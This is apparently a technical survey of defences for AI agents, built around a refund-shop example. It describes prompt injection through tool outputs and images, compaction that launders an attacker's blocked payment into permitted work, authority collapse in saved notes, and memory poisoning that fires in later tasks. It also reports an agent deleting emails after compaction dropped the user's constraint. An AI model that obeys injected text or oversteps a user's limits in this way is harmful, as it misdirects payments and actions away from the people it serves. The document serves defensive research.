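Data can also lose its label when it passes through tools. Zhong and colleagues describe one tool that accepts private data in messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent that messages its own user can then read the private data back without its label. The payment memo for order 4417 creates the same problem for integrity. If the harness labels the payment company's whole confirmation as trusted, that label also covers any text in the memo that came from the email.

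Yocam and colleagues hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. A harness that labels only the text returned by text tools doesn't label the image, and the instructions become readable when a later tool decodes the image. The attack always succeeded without a defence, and never succeeded when the harness marked the decoder's output as untrusted and tracked it up to the final call.

### Influence that leaves no copied text

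A tracker that looks for copied text misses some of the ways untrusted content affects an agent. Suppose a web page falsely states that the shop replaces damaged goods but doesn't refund them. The agent then orders a replacement, and the call contains only the order number, so the tracker finds no text copied from the page.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which looks for such influence in an agent's logs after a run. It builds a graph of how content moved between tools and memory, then examines each sensitive call:

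1. It compares the call's arguments with the untrusted content, looking for copied words and for text with a similar meaning.
2. If it finds no match, it replaces the untrusted content with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.
3. It reports the source, the call and the path between them, and a person decides whether the influence was harmful.

In tests on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of all the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

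The comparison measures detection, but FIDES is designed for prevention. In one scenario, a false search result makes the agent send its research to an outside address. Cai and colleagues count this as a miss for FIDES. In normal use, FIDES would have hidden the search result in a variable or, if the planner had chosen to read the result, applied its policy to the outgoing call. The researchers also built the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, so NeuroTaint may score lower on other logs.

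NeuroTaint runs after a payment is made, so it can't stop one. It would also report legitimate refunds, as would any alarm based on influence. It is more useful to an auditor who already knows something went wrong and wants to find the responsible source.

### Comparing defences inside and outside the prompt

A November 2026 study by Aljumaily and colleagues compared defences that help the model resist injections with monitors that use ordinary code to check each tool call. The strictest monitor allows only the calls and arguments that the user's task requires. The study used 13 tasks, 12 tools and two small open models, and ran 156 attacks on each model for each defence.

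The table shows how often the model obeyed the attack or, in the last row, how often the monitor let the harmful call through.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 0% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the monitor in place, the models still requested the harmful call in 64% and 84% of cases, so the protection came from the monitor's check. But on the larger model, spotlighting with a detector did better than the monitor. The attacks were fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the defence.

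In the paper's simulation of persistent attackers, every defence inside the prompt eventually failed in 100% of attack campaigns, while the strictest monitor blocked all severe actions. But the simulation assumes that defences inside the prompt weaken with each attempt, and the result for the larger model contradicts that assumption. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences are better evidence that persistent attackers usually get through.

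The quality of the monitor's code also matters. Out of 33 ways to disguise a harmful call, a simple list of permitted tools let through 27, a basic check of the arguments 18, a more careful check 6, and the task-bound monitor 1. One disguise was to add an extra recipient to a list, so a refund harness should compare the whole destination field with the original card instead of searching the field for the right number.

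Human approval without a monitor failed in the simulation because a compromised model could keep requesting approval until the reviewer made a mistake. The remedy was to automatically refuse requests beyond a set number. This part of the study involved no real reviewers.

### Combining outside limits with better-trained models

Willison argues that any exposure to malicious text taints everything the model then produces. Developers should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model controls what the model writes and any tool calls it can make. A filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by this standard, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

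Developers can therefore test a policy by assuming, for each value the model extracts from an email, that the customer chose it, and working out what the shop would lose. The refund policy passes because a false "yes" costs the shop at most $48.20. It would fail if the refund amount also came from the email.

Limits enforced outside the model can't prevent errors that the policy allows. Kolluri and colleagues note that a model can still invent facts or misunderstand its task, even when nobody is attacking. These limits also depend on someone writing good policies, and Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to do that.

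Better models reduce the remaining errors and make the limits less of a handicap. A quarantined model that resists injections will report the email's contents more accurately, and a stronger planner loses less when values are hidden from it. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, adding spotlighting and a detector to the strictest monitor cut the success rate of single attacks from 4% to 0.3%, but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 98% to 93%. The additions gave no extra protection when the attacker fully controlled the model.

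The shop should therefore set its limits as if the model had no resistance to injection. A better-trained model can reduce the number of undeserved $48.20 refunds, but its training doesn't justify letting an email determine the account.

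## Records that are summarised or saved to long-term memory

A harness can block a payment to an account named in the customer's email only while it can trace the account to that email. It can do this while the email is stored as a fixed record with its own label. But agents also summarise old tool results and save notes for later runs. In both cases a model writes new text, which may differ from the record and may omit its source.

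### From email to saved note

Suppose the customer's email about order 4417 reports the damage and mentions a bank account ending in 881 for refunds. The source can then disappear like this:

1. The email tool returns the text. The harness stores it as a fixed record and labels it untrusted.
2. The context window fills up, and a model writes a summary that includes "Refunds for this customer go to the account ending in 881."
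3. The harness replaces the old messages with the summary.
4. At the end of the run, the agent saves the same sentence to long-term memory.
5. Three weeks later, a staff member requests a refund on another of this customer's orders. The harness retrieves the note, and the agent pays the account ending in 881.

The email is still intact in the session log, but no later step reads it. The claim has also changed from a customer's wish to a rule. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which saved notes sometimes state a claim more confidently than the user did.

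*Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that the harnesses of some coding agents join all the messages into one string before the model summarises them, leaving only plain-text labels to show who is speaking. The harnesses don't neutralise similar labels inside untrusted content, so even an accurate summary can record a third party's text as the user's instruction.

Step 3 can cause the same confusion. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the summary entered the conversation as a user message.

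This undermines defences that use the user's request to decide what an agent may do. One of them, Progent, lists the permitted calls and blocks the rest. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits one transfer, to the attacker.

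Strong models often flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user stated a payee's account and later asked the agent to pay the rent, but an attacker's notice gave a different account. When Progent's allowlist was derived from the summary, it allowed the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. It never allowed that account when it was derived from the user's own words.

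Fei and colleagues prove that no check that reads only text can fully solve this:

```text
p(accept genuine) − p(accept forged)  ≤  TV(genuine, forged)
```

Total variation distance (TV) measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If forged notices look exactly like genuine ones, TV is 0 and the check accepts both equally often.

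The harness therefore has to record authorship outside the text. In Fei and colleagues' design, the harness signs each user message on arrival and keeps it unchanged through compaction. The agent reads the summary, but the program that sets permissions reads only the signed messages. That program also checks that no message is missing, repeated or out of order, and permits nothing if a check fails. In 40 attacked AgentDojo cases, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. If the user lets a document specify the account, though, the harness still has to authenticate the document's source.

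### User constraints lost in compaction

A summary can also omit limits that the user set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint. When the user repeated the constraint immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

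The researchers then put 15 constraints into 50 long histories for each of three kinds of work: chat, tool use and web research. The compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints taken from real GitHub issues.

Constraints survived more often in shorter histories and, usually, when they appeared near the end. For one method, calling a constraint important raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3%. Repeating it also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

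To fix this, Wang and colleagues store constraints outside the summary. A small model reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list, which the harness attaches after every compaction. This preserved 90–95% of constraints. In multiple-choice tests with two options per question, the share of answers that respected the constraints rose from about 54%, which is close to guessing, to 93–96%.

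The small model doesn't read tool results, so a command in the customer's email can't get onto the list unless a staff member pastes it into a message. A shop would also need a way to remove constraints that the staff member has withdrawn. Some agents broke a constraint that was in their context, so the harness should enforce the important ones in code. For example, if the staff member wants to see every refund before it is paid, the payment step can wait for approval.

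### Authority collapse

A saved note can lose the limits that its source placed on a claim. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. For example, the note "The user lives in Seattle" may come from the user or from a stranger's report. Only the user's statement should allow an agent to change the address in the user's profile, but the note can be the same in both cases.

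Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories to measure this. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim, while in the other the same claim came only from another source, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. They combined seven sets of note-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models.

Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination saved none of the unauthorised claims, so it could not mislabel any. On average, the models saved 17.8% of these claims without their limits and 8.2% with them, and left out the other 74.0%. When the instructions required the models to save the claim, the share saved without limits rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source reduced that share to 9.9%.

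The next test gave seven models a ready-made note and a task that depended on it. The table shows how often they took the action when the source didn't permit it and when it did.

| Form of the note | Action not permitted | Action permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

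The models could not tell the two cases apart from the claim alone. Describing the source in words helped only a little, but the labels made a large difference.

Zhan and colleagues tested a complete system that assigned its own labels. One model wrote the notes, a second identified the message behind each note, and ordinary code converted that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the number of permitted tasks completed barely changed, from 139 to 140.

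The result of zero applies to one system, and the researchers had selected its models with a validation set. The system showed the labels to the model but didn't enforce them. In the previous test, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the labels were correct but the note didn't also describe the source. A harness that handles payments should therefore check the labels in code.

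Authority collapse can occur without outside content. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's own action log back into its memory for three rounds. The model that wrote the notes created 171 permission records based only on those log lines, compared with 4 in a control. Legitimate work suffered most, falling 14.3 percentage points below the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

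### Memory poisoning

In a memory poisoning attack, someone plants content that an agent will save and act on later. Early attacks required a lot of access. AgentPoison (2024), for example, placed records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. A later attack, MINJA, needed only ordinary queries, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives its average success rate as 76.8%. But MINJA assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a memory.

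Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, showed that it can be enough for the agent to read a page. Their attack spans two tasks:

1. The agent does something ordinary on one website, such as shopping, and views a page where the attacker has posted hidden instructions.
2. The harness saves the whole history of the task, including the page.
3. Later, the user requests a related task on a different website, and the harness retrieves the old history as useful background.
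4. The instructions take effect, for example by making the agent post a favourable review of the attacker's product.

A rule that limits the agent to the current task's website doesn't prevent this, because by step 4 the agent has permission to use the second site.

The researchers tested about 280 pairs of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and classified-advertising sites. The attack succeeded most often against GPT-5-mini, at 32.5%, when the test environment dropped some clicks, reversed scrolling and garbled typed text. The attacker's text was written for an agent in difficulty, and without these problems it succeeded in only 3.6% of cases. The success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 6.4% to 23.4% when the problems were added, while the rates for two Qwen models barely changed. Agents facing these problems also had up to 37 steps instead of 15, so the extra chances to go wrong may explain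 part of the increase.

These rates apply only when the poisoned history is already in memory and relevant to the new task. The tests covered only raw histories. A summary might remove the attacker's text or, as in authority collapse, make it look more legitimate.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested saved notes with six newer models. Each worked as an office assistant for invented companies over 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. Without a defence, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of this difference came from which items the models saved. Llama saved every planted item, while Haiku saved only 6%. However, Haiku also saved only three of eight genuine payout accounts.

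The wording of the documents also affected how often the models saved something. The five models other than Llama saved something from only 34 of 290 documents that contained blunt commands. When the documents stated the false value plainly, four of the five each saved something from between 22 and 37 of 50 documents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent reads a false statement about a network's login procedure and saves it as company policy.

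These attacks are hard to notice because their effects are delayed. In *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), a single email plants content that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as health or money.

### Labelling a summary of mixed sources

Suppose a summary combines a staff member's instruction to refund the original card with a customer's email about another account. Marking the summary as trusted would let the customer choose where the money goes. The usual rule for combining labels makes the whole summary untrusted, so the staff member's instruction is no longer treated as trusted either.

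*Kairos* (2026) accepts this loss because nobody can yet reliably track a single value through a language model, and *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the same rule to derived notes.

Giving every note the most restrictive label from the history it came from is safe but can make memory almost useless. When Zhan and colleagues applied this rule, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did completed legitimate tasks. In Motwani's tests, the user's answers lost their trusted label when the harness merged them with outside notes. Three of the more cautious models then asked the user again, and between 42% and 52% of their exchanges with the user were about something the user had already told them.

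There are several ways to avoid a single label for everything.

| Approach | Treatment of the two accounts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate summaries | The staff member's instruction and the customer's request stay in different notes | Someone has to confirm outside facts before the agent acts on them |
| Sources for each claim | Each sentence links to the message or email behind it | A model may attach the wrong source or an incomplete one |
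| Admission rules | The harness decides which notes the agent sees for this task | It may leave out useful notes |

Motwani's enforced version keeps trusted and untrusted notes apart. An untrusted note can't start an action, and before an action uses an untrusted value, the harness shows the user the value and its source and asks for confirmation. No planted item succeeded with five of the models. With Llama, 4.7% succeeded, all because the simulated user approved one in ten false values. When that user approved half of them, the rate rose to 15.3%.

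Merely showing the labels reduced successful attacks to 0–1% for four models, but 15% still succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% against Llama. The planted texts were fixed, so adaptive attacks might succeed more often against visible labels.

With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests completed without help to 86% for every model, because 15 of the 105 requests (14%) each needed one exchange with the user to confirm a genuine fact from outside. After the user confirmed a fact, the harness treated it as the user's own statement and required no further confirmation. The number of confirmations a shop needs would therefore depend on how many different outside facts it uses, rather than on how many refunds it makes.

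In *PerMIT* (2026), notes never change once written. If the user confirms an untrusted note, the system creates a trusted copy and leaves the original in place.

Keeping a source for each claim lets a system trust some claims more than others. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) links every claim to its source and sets its authority by the channel it came through, so an email that names the manager as its author still has only the authority of an email. But these links can mislead when a note combines several facts. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that two facts may each have good support while the combined claim has none. For example, two records might show that a customer complained of damage and that the shop paid a refund, but they don't establish that the shop refunds every complaint.

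Admission rules can apply when the agent saves a note or when it reads one. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores possible notes on their likely usefulness, reliability, novelty, age and type before saving them. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, instead choose among saved notes for each request. A model describes the notes, for example as a current preference or an unverified fact, and ordinary code selects which ones enter the prompt.

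Liu and Ding compared two versions of admission rules for retrieved notes with pasting every retrieved note into the prompt. The first version judged whole notes and reduced failures by 6.7 percentage points. The second split each note into parts before judging them, so it could keep "I prefer brand A" and drop "its battery lasts longest". It reduced failures by 8.8 points. Both made the agent miss relevant preferences more often, by 7.6 points with the first version and 5.3 with the second. When a note contradicted evidence in the prompt, it still misled the model in 82–85% of cases, compared with 91.7% without admission rules and none without memory.

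These tests covered ordinary mistakes, such as using a preference where it didn't belong, but not attacks. Admission rules can keep irrelevant notes away from a refund, but a relevant note can still lack authority. For example, an attacker's account number is highly relevant to a payment. Separate notes are a better basis for the payment check because the harness can label them according to the message's source. Links for each claim still help trace a note back to the original email.

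### Notes that are no longer true

A correctly labelled note may also be out of date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks in which facts reversed without notice, changing the right choice of tool. Agents whose memory kept every old entry available succeeded in 21.0% of tasks after the reversal, compared with 30.9% for agents with no memory. The old entries still matched the task, so the agents kept following them.

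TEPA, the researchers' own system, revokes entries that new evidence contradicts, and it succeeded in 95.0% of the same tasks. It gives each entry a key that identifies its subject, then counts the results that support it (*s*) and contradict it (*f*):

```text
q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

TEPA revokes an entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five results. An entry with ten supporting results would need 25 contradictions to fall that low, so a second rule revokes an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34%, given at least three results.

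A refund agent usually doesn't need to infer a change this way, because one lookup is enough if the database returns a new price. On an outside benchmark that stated new facts directly, using the newest value and using TEPA both reached 89.0% accuracy, while keeping everything available reached 58.3%.

TEPA's advantage in the simulations also depended on clear keys and fixed rules for choosing actions. For changing user preferences, a version that tested new entries before using them did no better overall than using no memory. TEPA's accuracy was only 4.0% on questions that required combining several facts.

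Using the newest value can also help an attacker, because a later email could replace the staff member's instruction. TEPA's entries have no field for the source. Motwani's enforced system avoids this by ranking a value from the user above any other. An email should be able to prompt a question about the refund account, but not revoke the existing instruction.

### Revoking notes without changing the log

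The memory that did worse than none was append-only in the sense that every entry stayed available to the agent. A harness can keep an append-only log and still show the agent only the current notes, by adding revocations as new events:

```text
41  save     n-7    "Refund the original card"              source: staff message
42  save     n-8    "Customer's account ends in 881"        source: email r-0188
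57  save     n-12   "Pay this customer's account 881"       derived from: n-8
63  revoke   r-0188 reason: fraudulent email
```

The harness finds the current notes by reading the events in order and leaving out anything derived from a revoked source. After event 63, only `n-7` remains available. An auditor who replays the log up to event 60 can still see all three notes, including the one that led to a wrong payment. TEPA similarly moves revoked entries to an archive, and *MoM* (2026) keeps current values on top of a ledger of their history.

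The retrieval code has to enforce the revocation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that mark old facts as invalid but keep them. None enforced the mark by default, and the revoked fact could rank above its replacement and lead the agent to an unsafe action. Their remedy is a separate guard that withholds revoked records from the agent. Showing the agent both the old and new values is also risky, because agents in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) sometimes averaged them or chose the old one.

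Some questions require the old entries, such as when a patient asks how the timing of a medicine has changed (*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, 2026). A revoked record can also still be authentic. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a genuine booking confirmation can still be traced after someone cancels the booking. The harness can therefore return old entries, clearly marked, for questions about history while keeping them away from the payment step.

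Revoking a source works only if later notes keep their links to it. At the end of Motwani's tests, the harness retracted every document that contained a planted item. Depending on the model, 67–93% of the saved items remained when notes had no source labels, compared with none when they did. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine notes were also removed. Some probably would be, because the labels covered everything the agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session.

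The harness also has to keep the links after a record is confirmed. If a staff member approved the account ending in 881 before anyone discovered the fraud, the trusted copy should still point to the email, so that the harness can find the copy and ask for approval again. Summaries that contain the account should also point to the email, so that the harness can find them and rebuild them from the remaining records. The revocation, like the record of a used approval, has to survive a rollback.
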